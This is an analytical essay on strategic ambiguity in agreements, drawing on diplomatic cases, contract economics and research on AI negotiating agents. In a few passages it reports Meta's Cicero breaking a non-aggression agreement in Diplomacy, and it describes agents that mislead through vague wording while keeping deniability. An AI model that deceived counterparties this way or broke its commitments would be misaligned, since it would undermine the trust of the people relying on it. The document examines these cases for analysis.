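# Vague commitments and undetectable breach: strategic ambiguity in agreements between negotiating agents

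## Agreements, breaches and unclear wording

Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of unclear wording by someone who could have been clearer. Governments use it in treaties and companies use it in contracts, and AI programs that negotiate agreements may do the same. An agent here is any party that can make an agreement and then act on it, whether a person, a firm, a state or a program. An agent that faces a penalty for breaking its word can keep its word, or it can promise so vaguely that nobody can prove it broke the promise. Diplomats, lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how much harm vague promises do, and readers need a few terms to follow that disagreement.

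### Commitments, breaches and monitors

A commitment is a statement by which an agent binds itself to act, or not to act, in some way toward another party, the counterparty, who relies on it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea precisely enough to program, using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate before each round and then all move their armies and fleets at the same time. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to an agent in the present situation. A contract specifies a smaller set *R* within *A*, and the agent agrees to choose its next action from *R*. A breach is any action in *A* but outside *R*.

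*R* can be wide or narrow. Under the contract that Kramár and colleagues call Peace, it contains every move that keeps the agent's units out of the other player's provinces and supply centres and doesn't help anyone else attack them, which leaves many moves. Under another of their contracts, *R* contains only one action, because each side names the exact order for every unit it has. The AI agents in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) write similarly detailed agreements. Two players on a board of coloured tiles have up to eight turns to agree, tile by tile, who gives whom a chip of which colour. Each of these sets is defined precisely enough for a program to check whether any given move is in it.

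The monitor is whoever or whatever makes that comparison, and may be a court, an observer or a piece of software. To report a breach, it needs a record of the words, a record of the conduct, and a rule that links them by sorting conduct into permitted and forbidden. In the Diplomacy contracts, the contract is itself the set *R*, so it supplies the rule. Ordinary sentences don't supply one, so somebody has to derive the set from the words, and unclear wording prevents this. Even if both records are complete, the monitor then cannot report a breach, because it is unclear which actions the words exclude.

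Courts deal with this by supplying a rule themselves, which gives them more to decide. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare a duty to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a duty to deliver a widget "of merchantable quality". The parties to the ten-pound contract may still dispute the evidence (the seller's employee weighed the widget before delivery, the buyer's employee the day after), but the court knows it is looking for the weight. To apply "merchantable", the court must first decide which facts count towards merchantability and how heavily, and then whether the evidence establishes them. Scott and Triantis call these facts proxies. Parties who use a vague term leave the court to choose the proxies at trial, instead of fixing them with a precise term when they sign.

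### Kinds of unclear wording

If a supplier writes "we will deliver biweekly", the word "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. A supplier who delivers every second Friday has breached the agreement on the first reading and complied on the second. This is ambiguity in the strict sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves for expressions with more than one legitimate meaning.

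"We will deliver promptly" is vague because it has one general sense but no clear border. Delivery within an hour is prompt and delivery after a year is not, but some delivery times in between are not clearly either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes a definition that Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1902, which fits commitments closely. Under this definition, a proposition is vague when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible states of things as "excluded or allowed". More investigation does not help with such cases, because the speaker's own habits of language leave them undecided.

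The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* draws "tall" as a curve rather than a sharp border, assuming that the threshold for tallness varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then clears the threshold half the time, and a man of 190 cm about 98% of the time. A similar curve for "promptly" would fall gradually over hours or days of delay, while one for "by 17:00 on Friday" would drop all at once at the deadline.

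The same entry classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because one vague word stands for many more precise ones. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, holds that the two differ in their essential features. The distinction matters to a monitor because the two allow different defences. A speaker can clear up an ambiguous word afterwards by saying which meaning was intended, and still be using the word literally. A speaker can't settle a borderline case this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of vagueness, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. So the supplier with the biweekly contract can claim to have intended the other meaning, while the supplier who promised to be prompt can only argue that Monday was not clearly too late.

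Omission is simpler. "We will deliver 500 units" gives no date, though its wording is neither ambiguous nor vague. Unless the monitor supplies a date, *R* contains delivery on any day. Tirole (1999) observes in *Incomplete Contracts* that many contracts are vague or silent on a number of key features. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each party must do in every circumstance.

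A commitment can also be hedged, as in "We will try to deliver 500 units by 17:00 on Friday." The quantity and the hour are exact, but the promise is only to try. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. Under the text given in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a duty of best efforts requires the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. The commentary to Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* notes that parties sometimes use such clauses to weaken the standard for the main obligation because of uncertainties they face.

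People usually call all of these "strategic ambiguity" when an agent chooses them for advantage, though only "biweekly" is ambiguous in the linguist's sense. This loose usage is well established. For example, people describe the United States' policy on Taiwan as strategic ambiguity, though strictly it is unspecific. Negotiators call it "constructive ambiguity" when they agree on unclear words so that both sides can sign despite an open dispute.

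Wording that is clear to the parties can also be unclear to an outsider. Lim and Wu (2023), in *Vague language and context dependence*, describe two interviewers who report in turn to a committee chair. Alice scores a candidate's ability and Bob the candidate's personality, each from 0 to 100, and the chair should hire if the scores add up to at least 100. Each interviewer may say only "high" or "low". Alice uses a threshold of 50. Bob then does best to use a threshold of 25 if Alice said "high" and 75 if she said "low". Someone who reads only Bob's message cannot tell which threshold he used, but the chair, who heard Alice, can. If all scores are equally likely, this method produces a wrong decision one time in eight, compared with one time in four if Bob also used a threshold of 50. In Lim and Wu's laboratory experiments, people learned to talk this way. A monitor that reads a single message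 from a long correspondence may be in the same position as the outsider.

### Lies, honest doubt and open breach

A supplying agent that has already sold its stock elsewhere is lying if it writes "you will have 500 units by Friday." *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which assesses an AI system's play at Diplomacy, builds on the usual definition of a lie as saying what one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. In *A static Theory of Promises*, a framework meant for both humans and machines, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) describe a deception as an announced intention paired with a hidden one that the agent actually holds, where the two cannot both be carried out.

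Vague wording often escapes this definition. Suppose the agent plans from the start to deliver on Monday and writes "we will make reasonable efforts to deliver promptly". The plan and the sentence can arguably both come true. But a counterparty who took the sentence to mean Friday may be just as badly misled, and the agent keeps deniability, the ability to disown what others understood without answering for it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* mentions top Diplomacy players who deliberately deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

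An agent may make a commitment sincerely, then change its plans and break it without telling anyone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* still counts this as deception, because it leaves the listener acting on a false belief.

Honest uncertainty can look much like a hedge. A supplier that says "The carrier may not run on Friday; we put the chance of delivery by 17:00 at about 70%" commits to little, but it shares what it knows, and the counterparty can plan around it. The counterparty can also check such estimates over many orders, since about seven deliveries in ten should arrive on time. "We will try" might express the same doubt, or it might come from an agent that knows what it will do. The two cases differ in whether the speaker had anything clearer to say.

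Recognizing an open breach doesn't require this kind of interpretation. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. Cicero attacked Russia anyway. When the human asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to turn on Austria first. Neither side disputed what the agreement meant or that Cicero had broken it.

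### Observable and verifiable conduct

The conduct discussed so far has been in plain view, but often it is not. Economists call conduct observable if the counterparty can see it, and verifiable if the counterparty can also prove it to a monitor. Dimitri (2018), in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts*, adds that a court must justify its verdict as well as reach the right one. In his example, one person owes another a euro if it rains. The court learns that the streets were wet, that almost everybody was wet, that there was thunder and that there was some sunlight. The court should conclude that it rained, but it should not base that conclusion on the sunlight. The two parties were outside at the time and do not have to justify their conclusion to anyone.

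Effort is the standard example of something that is hard to verify. Dimitri imagines a worker whose effort is low or high and whose output, 0 or 1, depends partly on luck. If the contract pays for output, a court need only check the output. If it pays for effort, the court has to distinguish a hard worker who had bad luck from an idle one with the same output. Definitions of verifiability differ on whether the cost of doing so matters. Under Dimitri's, effort is verifiable if some monitoring device could reveal it, however expensive. Scott and Triantis call a fact nonverifiable when the cost of establishing it at trial outweighs the benefit of having the clause.

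Unverifiable conduct and unclear wording are separate problems, and either can prevent a monitor from determining whether a breach occurred. If a truck leaves 500 units in an unwatched yard, the buyer may know that they arrived on Saturday but be unable to prove it, however exact the contract is. A warehouse log that records every arrival to the second would solve that problem, but if the contract only requires the seller to deliver "promptly", the log can't settle whether Saturday was soon enough.

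### One delivery under two wordings

A purchasing agent needs parts, and a supplying agent has them to sell. They can write "500 units by 17:00 on Friday" or "we will make reasonable efforts to deliver promptly". The first is an explicit term, which states who does what, how much and by when, so that a monitor can check it against the record. The second is an open term, whose content is not settled until someone judges the conduct. Even the explicit term leaves some details unstated. We assume here that "by 17:00" refers to arrival at the buyer's warehouse, on the buyer's clock, and that the monitor has the messages and the warehouse log.

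| What the log records | "500 units by 17:00 on Friday" | "Reasonable efforts to deliver promptly" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 units on Friday at 16:00 | Kept | No ground to report a breach |
| 500 units on Monday | Breach, by lateness | Cannot tell |
| 300 units on Friday, no more | Breach, 200 units short | Cannot tell |

Under the explicit term, the monitor doesn't need to know why the supplier failed to comply. The verdict is the same whether a road flooded or another customer made a better offer. This simplifies monitoring but may be hard on the supplier.

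Whether the supplying agent has breached the open term depends on why it delivered too little. If 300 units arrive on Friday because a machine broke down and the agent shipped everything it had, a monitor applying the UNIDROIT test would probably find that it made reasonable efforts. If the agent had all 500 units and sent 200 to someone who paid more, the monitor would probably find a breach. But the log shows 300 units in both cases, and the agent has the evidence that distinguishes them (stock levels, production records, other orders). The open term also doesn't state a quantity, so the monitor would have to find the figure of 500 in earlier messages, if it appears there.

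The Monday delivery also raises the question of what "promptly" means. The UNIDROIT Principles, as published on UNILEX, give some help in deciding how strict a duty the parties created. They list four factors: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the usual degree of risk, and the other party's power to influence performance. None of these factors settles whether delivery after a weekend's delay is prompt. The purchasing agent may well judge that the supplier failed, while the supplying agent judges that it did what it said. Bergstra and Burgess hold that a promise is kept or not kept from a particular observer's point of view, and that it is broken only if no reasonable point of view would count it as kept. By that standard, the supplier's promise is not broken. They add that the promiser may have intended exactly this kind of disagreement.

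Agents can use the same vague wording for different purposes. One supplying agent writes "reasonable efforts" because it does not yet know whether the carrier will run, and the buyer prefers a flexible deal to none, so the wording helps both parties. Another writes it because it plans to hold the stock for a higher bidder until the weekend, which protects the supplier and harms the buyer. Defenders of open wording have the first case in mind, while critics have the second. A monitor with access only to the messages and the delivery log may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

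## The case for ambiguity in diplomacy

Diplomats who use constructive ambiguity deliberately write the unclear clause together. Neither delegation is deceiving the other, unlike a supplier that secretly holds stock for a higher bidder. The Center for Israel Education notes that each can sign without giving up its original position.

### What defenders hope to gain

*Good Agreement?* (Arnault, 2006) distinguishes two schools of thought about peace agreements. The "constitutive" school holds that a peace process is as strong or as weak as the agreement behind it. Its members therefore want mediators to insist on precise wording, feasible terms and a detailed timetable, even when the parties are impatient to sign. The "instrumental" school regards the agreement as one stage in a long transition. Its members accept ambiguities, gaps and even unworkable clauses to avoid losing momentum. They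 expect the parties to clarify the text later, and some disputes to lose importance as former enemies get used to accommodating each other.

This argument works only if time makes the dispute easier to settle. Suppose two armies agree clearly on a ceasefire and unclearly on a border. If the ceasefire holds and the soldiers go home, a border compromise that was unthinkable at signing may become tolerable. But if one side spends those years building on the disputed land, the compromise gets harder, and each side can also claim that the other has already agreed to its reading.

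Defenders also argue that ambiguity helps leaders win support at home. Toft, a political scientist who studies how wars end, draws on Robert Putnam's idea of diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which leaders must bargain abroad while selling the deal to their own side. The first recorded peace treaty, between Egypt and the Hittites, survives in two versions, written in different languages for each side's home audience. In Toft's view, the peace held because each side could tell its people a story they would accept. Such wording may mislead the public without misleading either negotiator.

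People usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, who ran US diplomacy under Nixon and Ford. He often used such ambiguity in the talks that followed the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army near Suez, and the UN Security Council had demanded a return to the lines of October 22, which would have freed the army. Israel refused. On November 11 Egypt and Israel signed a six-point agreement that promised immediate discussions "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions" as part of a wider separation of forces. Egypt could read this as a promise that Israel would withdraw, with only the details left to discuss, while Israel could read it as a promise only to talk. In January 1974 they signed a disengagement agreement under which Israel withdrew across the Suez Canal, well behind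 the October 22 lines, so nobody had to decide which reading was right.

Kissinger also negotiated the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, in which the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regard Taiwan as part of China. Washington kept the verb in 1979, when it established diplomatic relations with Beijing. The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) points out that the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. To acknowledge a position is to admit that someone holds it. Beijing could treat the sentence as a concession, and Washington could deny that it had endorsed anything. The article argues that without such wording the two countries might not have been able to establish relations, which is plausible, but there was no negotiation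 without it to compare.

### Resolution 242

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which sets out two principles for a lasting peace. One is an end to belligerency, with respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The other is the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict".

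If the drafters had written "from the territories", the phrase would have covered all of them. Without the article, it can mean all of them or only some. "Remove shoes before entering" applies to every shoe, but "she withdrew money from accounts in London" may leave some of her London accounts untouched. *Peace in the Middle East — or constructive ambiguity in reverse* (Sachs, 2025) translates "des territoires", the wording of the equally official French text, as "from the territories". Lawyers could therefore cite the French text to argue for full withdrawal, or the English text to argue that it was not required.

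Arab states later held that Israel had to withdraw from all the territory it had taken. They could also point to the preamble, which rules out the acquisition of territory by war. Israel held that the extent of the withdrawal was negotiable, and relied on the clause about secure boundaries. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the resolution, also gave that clause great weight. He did not regard the pre-war lines as secure, and he appears never to have intended the resolution to include the definite article.

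On the Arab reading, the set *R* of permitted actions contains only full withdrawal, while on the Israeli reading it contains any withdrawal the parties might agree on. Pehar adds in *Diplomatic Ambiguity* that the resolution is too brief to specify which party should take which steps. Inserting "the" would still have left open whether Israel had to withdraw before or after the Arab states made peace.

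Both sides knew that the text was unclear. As Pehar describes it, the Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted withdrawal from all the territories, Israel and the United States wanted room to revise the borders, and the drafters tried to satisfy both. Israel gained more in the following years because its army already held the land and nobody could prove a breach. According to a memoir by the Egyptian foreign minister Mahmoud Riad, which Pehar cites, by 1969 President Nasser was negotiating on the basis of Resolution 242 only for appearances and compared the talks to a "dark room" with no exit for Egypt.

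Egypt eventually recovered all of Sinai, but through its 1979 peace treaty with Israel rather than Resolution 242. The treaty provided for a phased withdrawal, which Toft notes was tied to compliance and backed by an international monitoring force. Defenders can fairly say that 242 gave both governments a document to cite until they were ready to write that treaty. No similar treaty has settled the future of the West Bank or the Golan Heights.

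### Weapons in the Good Friday Agreement

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended thirty years of violence in Northern Ireland, and people usually consider it a success. Unionists wanted the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group linked to the party Sinn Féin, to disarm before Sinn Féin entered government. The IRA did not take part in the talks. As a compromise, the participants promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the decommissioning of all paramilitary arms within two years of the referendums on the Agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

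The clause called for all weapons to be given up by May 2000, so the amount and the deadline were exact. But it only required the parties to use their influence, so it was hedged in the same way as "we will try to deliver 500 units by 17:00 on Friday". Sinn Féin could miss the target without breaching the promise, and it could always say that it had little influence. The closing words also let republicans argue that disarmament should keep pace with other reforms. The clause did not make disarmament a condition for taking seats in the new government.

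The unionists knew this. On the last day of the talks David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, obtained a letter from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, saying that in his view decommissioning should begin straight away. The letter was not part of the Agreement and bound none of the other parties. Later that month, the IRA announced that it would not disarm. Sinn Féin would therefore probably not have supported an Agreement that required the IRA to disarm by a fixed date.

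The dispute then held up the new institutions for years. The parties did not form a government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it the following February because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The May 2000 deadline passed, and the IRA did not put its first weapons beyond use until October 2001. In September 2005 the independent international commission overseeing the process reported that the IRA had decommissioned all its arms. Power-sharing, which had collapsed again in 2002, returned in 2007.

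Sinn Féin gained most from the wording, since it entered government before the IRA had given up a single weapon. Trimble lost unionist voters over it to a rival party that had opposed the deal. Yet the IRA kept its ceasefire while the politicians argued, and it did disarm, though five years late. Toft cites this agreement, among others, as evidence that public blowups and threats to walk out are normal stages of peacemaking.

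### Deception and unequal power

Ambiguity had critics long before Kissinger. François de Callières, whose eighteenth-century treatise on negotiation Pehar quotes, warned that obscure terms in a treaty give a pretext to whichever party wants to restart the war. In the 1960s the strategist Fred Iklé made a similar criticism of the 1945 Yalta Declaration. He argued that Stalin knew what the Americans expected for Poland and used the text's ambiguities to justify doing something else. Kissinger himself once described Soviet diplomacy as borrowing the West's language, distorting its meaning and leaving opponents hesitant.

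Pehar reconstructs how these complaints arise. One party knows that a clause has two meanings, while the other notices only one and signs in good faith. The first party then insists on the meaning the other missed. The deceived party can protest but cannot prove that its own reading is right, because the words support both.

This account applies only if one party missed the second meaning, and such cases are hard to find. Averell Harriman, a close aide to President Roosevelt, recalled that Roosevelt knew of the ambiguities at Yalta and did not mind them as long as he could interpret them to suit himself. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that ambiguity can do good when the parties consent to it. But parties that consent to an unclear clause may not benefit from it equally. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied conflict, argued that the ambiguities in the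 1993 Oslo Declaration of Principles between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization made agreement possible but then favoured Israel, because the stronger party is better placed to settle an open question its own way.

The Oslo negotiators put off the questions of Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders. In a 1995 follow-up agreement, both sides promised not to take any step that would change the status of the West Bank and Gaza before a final settlement. Palestinians read this as a ban on expanding Israeli settlements, while Israel took "status" to mean legal status and kept building. The Palestinian negotiators knew that the hardest questions were still open but, according to the Palestinian writer Bishara, whom Pehar quotes, they came to believe that they could take what was on offer and ask for the rest in the final talks. If so, they misjudged how the situation would change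 in the intervening years. Pehar argues in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* that ambiguities are only sure to disappear if the parties develop a shared set of beliefs, and after Oslo the two sides' beliefs moved further apart.

Brookings' *When Ambiguity is Destructive*, an opinion article from early 2014, blames the wording more directly. It argues that throughout the 1990s, disagreements over how to interpret the provisions led to endless delays, renegotiation and signed agreements that the parties never carried out, all of which eroded trust. The article was aimed at a new framework that US Secretary of State John Kerry was then seeking, in talks that collapsed that spring. US officials were considering a reference to "Palestinian aspirations in Jerusalem" instead of stating who would govern the city.

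The Brookings account is plausible, but distrust also makes people quarrel over wording, so causation could run the other way. The article does not show how a clearer text would have fared. Even by its own account, a more detailed American proposal would almost certainly have come at the Palestinians' expense and made it harder for their leaders to stay in the talks, which is close to what defenders of ambiguity argue.

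Ambiguity may also fail to win agreement. In early 1999 mediators met Serb and Kosovo-Albanian delegations at Rambouillet, near Paris, to settle the future of Kosovo, a Yugoslav province with an Albanian majority. The Albanians demanded a referendum on independence and the Serbs refused one. The mediators proposed that an international meeting work out a final settlement after three years, "on the basis of the will of the people" and several other considerations. Pehar reports that the United States privately assured the Albanians that this meant a referendum, and the Serbs saw that it could mean this. Another article of the draft made the head of the international mission the final authority on interpreting the civilian parts of the agreement, and Pehar suggests that this may have troubled the Serbs more than the clause itself. The Serbs rejected the draft, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia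 on March 24.

### The Abidjan Accord

In November 1996 the government of Sierra Leone and the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) signed a peace accord in Abidjan, and within months they were fighting again. For *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, Foday-Musa (2026) interviewed 40 people about the accord, including former officials, RUF members and international mediators. Over 85% of them called the language of key sections vague. RUF representatives read the amnesty as complete immunity for all fighters, while government officials thought it depended on disarmament. One former peace monitor recalled that the government expected the RUF to disarm first and the RUF expected political reforms first. Foday-Musa concludes that opponents of peace on both sides exploited these ambiguities, claiming to comply while undermining the accord.

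The design cannot support a strong claim about causes. Foday-Musa picked people for their knowledge of the peace process and found others through them, so the percentages describe only these 40 people. The interviews took place in 2023, more than 26 years after the signing, and by then everyone knew the accord had failed. Foday-Musa conducted no comparable interviews about an agreement that survived.

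The accord's text also contradicts some of what the study reports. Interviewees complained that the accord did not name the foreign forces that had to leave or set a date for their exit, and Foday-Musa writes that it did not provide for international monitors. But Article 12 names Executive Outcomes, a South African private military company fighting for the government, and requires it to leave five weeks after a neutral monitoring group deploys. Article 11 provides for that group to come from the international community. The accord was fairly explicit on these points, and the two sides still went back to war.

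Foday-Musa accepts that ambiguity was not the only cause, and also mentions weak state institutions, limited outside enforcement, and the RUF leadership's wish to keep its military leverage and its hold on resource-rich land. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, instead attributes the failure to the army, which opposed the terms and made the agreement obsolete with its coup in May 1997. A clearer amnesty clause would probably not have stopped officers who objected to the deal itself.

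### Gaza in 2025 and Iran in 2026

In Sachs's account of the 2025 Gaza negotiations, the text was fairly clear but the parties' answers were vague. On September 29, the United States released a 20-point plan under which all Israeli hostages would go free within 72 hours, Israel would withdraw in stages linked to demilitarization, and Hamas would have no role in governing Gaza "directly, indirectly, or in any form". Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accepted the plan while expecting that Hamas would keep some of its weapons and that Israeli forces would therefore stay. Hamas also "accepted" it, but did not mention giving up its weapons and called for a Palestinian administration based on a unanimous Palestinian position, which would have given Hamas a veto. President Trump treated both answers as acceptance.

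Both sides must have known that the other had not fully accepted the plan. A ceasefire took effect on October 10, and Hamas released the last 20 living hostages three days later. When the UN Security Council endorsed the plan in November, Hamas was still armed and Israeli troops still held roughly half of Gaza. Israel had its living hostages back, Hamas had survived, and neither had changed its position on disarmament. Sachs, writing just before the ceasefire, thought even a partial one would be an extraordinarily good outcome, but warned that it might turn into a low-level guerrilla war. He attributed the timing partly to American pressure on Israel, Qatari pressure on Hamas and exhaustion after two years of war. The vague answers let the parties act on those pressures, but similar answers might have achieved nothing a year earlier.

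The United States and Iran ended a military conflict in 2026 with an agreement that both described as a success. Iranian officials insisted that it covered de-escalation in Lebanon, and Israeli leaders denied this. Toft regards such contradictions as a sign that negotiations are working, since each government is speaking to its own people. She worries more about what the agreement leaves out. Under the terms she describes, the United States lifts its blockade, releases frozen funds and promises more than $300 billion for reconstruction. Iran reopens the Strait of Hormuz and dilutes its enriched uranium, but keeps the equipment to enrich more. The two governments left enrichment to a final deal, and when Toft wrote, nobody had yet drafted the Security Council resolution meant to enforce the agreement.

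Both governments know that enrichment is unresolved. The delay helps Iran, which keeps its equipment while the talks go on, though the United States gets an open strait in return. Clearer wording would not answer either of Toft's main objections, which are that the deal has almost no penalties for a party that walks away and that Israel and Hezbollah, which could wreck it, never signed.

### Judging ambiguity by failed agreements

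A list of vague agreements that collapsed is weak evidence against vagueness, because negotiators write ambiguous clauses where they cannot agree, and those disputes are the most likely to restart a war. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker to begin with. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would need to compare clear and unclear agreements in equally hard conflicts. The comparison should also include negotiations that broke down because someone insisted on clarity, but these produced no agreement to study.

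Quantitative research has mostly looked at features of agreements other than clarity of wording. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) reviews statistical studies of how the content of civil war agreements relates to how long the peace lasts. It lists four approaches to design, and clarity of wording is not one of them. Foday-Musa suggests future studies could measure how specific each clause is across many agreements. Such a study would still have to account for how hard each dispute was.

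Park comes closer, with a study of 50 civil war cease-fires from 1989 to 2008. It counts five features that make an agreement flexible: a way to amend particular terms, a way to amend the whole agreement, plans for further talks on its details, plans for talks on new issues, and no statement that the agreement is binding. Each additional feature was associated with a 46% higher risk of violation at any given time, counting from the date the agreement took effect. Counting from the date of signing, the figure was 32% and the statistical evidence was weaker. Park's explanation is that the prospect of later talks gives each side a reason to fight for a better position before they begin; if so, postponing a dispute can make it worse.

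But a flexible agreement can also be precise. A cease-fire can name every checkpoint and include an exact procedure for amending the list. To address the selection problem, Park adjusts for factors such as the number of signatories, the presence of armed groups that did not sign, and whether the war had already ended. Of the 40 cease-fires signed before or just as the fighting stopped, 37 had at least one flexible feature, compared with 8 of the 10 signed later, and the later ones were much less likely to break down. Park advises caution about treating the result as causal, because unobserved differences might still explain it.

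Fortna approaches the problem in cease-fires between states by controlling for other factors that affect the chances of peace, such as a decisive victory or a history of conflict. With these controls, stronger agreements kept the peace for longer. Fortna's measures of strength include demilitarized zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for resolving disputes. A joint commission could be especially useful under an ambiguous agreement, because the parties can bring it their disputes over what the agreement means. Park found no such benefit in civil wars, where the parties violated 90% of the cease-fires that provided for joint committees.

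Egypt and Israel signed two frameworks at Camp David in 1978, on the same day and with the same mediator, President Carter. One, for peace between the two countries, specified full Israeli withdrawal from Sinai in exchange for security provisions, and it led to a treaty within a year. The other dealt mainly with the Palestinians. It promised "full autonomy" to the people of the West Bank and Gaza, left the powers of their governing authority to later negotiation, and was never implemented. Brookings attributes the Sinai framework's success to its clear end point. But Sinai was also the easier dispute. Egypt and Israel could write clearly about it because they had agreed on what would happen to it, whereas the Palestinians were not even at Camp David.

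## The case for leaving contract terms open

Unlike most diplomats, companies can usually have a court decide what an unclear clause means, and this changes what they can gain from writing one. Two firms that agree on "reasonable efforts" know that a court may later decide which efforts were reasonable, and that they will have to pay for the decision. Some economists and lawyers argue that such a term can leave both firms better off than an exact one, even if the exact wording would cost nothing to write.

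### Why contracts have gaps

The oldest explanation for gaps in contracts is that they save effort. A supplier and a buyer could write down what happens if the carrier goes on strike, the road floods or the price of steel doubles, but each clause takes time to think of and negotiate, and most of these events will never happen. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) describes the usual view as a trade-off between the cost of drafting and the cost of enforcement. If a problem is unlikely, it may be cheaper to write a vague term now and accept a small chance of an expensive dispute later. The vague term may also cover events neither side thought of.

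Reading a contract takes effort too. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, points out that anyone can copy a clause from a book, but the other party has to work out what it is worth and whether it contains a trap. In one of his examples, a man selling a load of lumber offers to deliver it for an extra $50. The buyer gains if hiring a deliveryman would have cost $80 and loses if it would have cost $30. If finding out is too much trouble, the buyer may refuse a clause that would have helped both of them, and sellers may stop proposing such clauses.

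Asking for a clause can also give away information. In Rasmusen's example, an athlete who asks for extra health insurance may lead the employer to suspect that he is unwell and offer a lower salary. Choi and Triantis add that some advisers are paid only if the parties sign, so these advisers have a reason to leave awkward points alone. The two also note that vague language helps companies reach a deal, much as it helps diplomats, because each side can read it the way it wants.

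Economists disagree about how much the difficulty of foreseeing events matters. Maskin and Tirole, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who cannot describe future events can still write a contract in terms of what they stand to gain or lose. They show that under two assumptions, which most models of incomplete contracts satisfy, this inability makes no difference to what a contract can achieve. Oliver Hart and John Moore answered this criticism in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the theory of incomplete contracts rigorous.

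The other standard explanation is that some conduct, like the effort of Dimitri's worker, cannot be verified. This can also be a reason to leave out terms that a court could enforce. Rasmusen gives the example of a salesman whose contract requires 40 hours a week and pays him according to his sales. Nobody can verify how much time he spends helping other salesmen, so he spends none. The employer might do better to drop the commission, even though sales are easy to verify.

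### Discretion as an incentive

In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue that when courts cannot verify some conduct, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified as well, even if courts could verify it.

Suppose a buyer wants parts packed carefully, but the warehouse log does not record how carefully the supplier packed them. The contract could require the buyer to place a second order next month, and it would be easy to check whether the buyer did. But a supplier that is sure of the second order has less reason to pack the first one carefully. If the contract leaves the second order up to the buyer, the buyer can reward careful packing and punish careless packing without having to prove how the parts were packed.

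Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, a title borrowed from Bernheim and Whinston, illustrates this with a small game. An employee decides whether to work for a competitor after leaving the company, and the employer sees that choice before deciding what to pay. A court can enforce promises about pay but not a promise to stay away from competitors, because the law makes that promise void. In Bernheim and Whinston's theory, the reason would be that the court cannot verify the conduct, but the reasoning is otherwise the same. Each cell of the payoff table lists the employee's payoff first and the employer's second.

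| | Employer pays wage and severance | Employer pays wage only | Employer pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee stays away from competitors | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Employee joins a competitor | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |

The employee can also turn down the job, in which case both get 0. Without a contract, the employee does turn it down, foreseeing that the employer will do best by paying nothing no matter what the employee does.

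Now suppose the contract requires the employer to pay both the wage and the severance. The employee gets 4 by joining a competitor and 3 by staying away, so the employee joins one and the employer loses 2. If the contract requires the wage and rules out severance, the employee again joins a competitor, getting 2 instead of 1, and the employer loses 1. The employer would not sign either contract.

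A third contract requires the wage but lets the employer choose whether to pay severance. If the employee stays away from competitors, the employer prefers to pay severance, because it gets 2 by paying and 1 by withholding. If the employee joins a competitor, the employer prefers to withhold it, because it loses 1 by withholding and 2 by paying. The employee therefore stays away, expecting 3 for doing so and 2 for joining a competitor. Both parties do better than they would with no contract, but only because this one leaves severance open.

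Leaving the term open works only if the employer's discretion is credible, which means that when the time comes, the employer must want to reward good conduct and withhold the reward after bad conduct. Bernheim and Whinston's result, as Sanga explains it, applies when one party moves first and the two actions are strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If both parties must choose at the same time, leaving the term open generally gains them nothing.

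The payoffs above make the employer's promise credible by assumption. In practice, a company may see little reason to pay someone who has already left and kept the bargain. Sanga's main example therefore swaps two payoffs, so that after good conduct the employer gets 1 if it pays severance and 2 if it does not. The employer then always withholds the severance, and the third contract fails if the game is played once.

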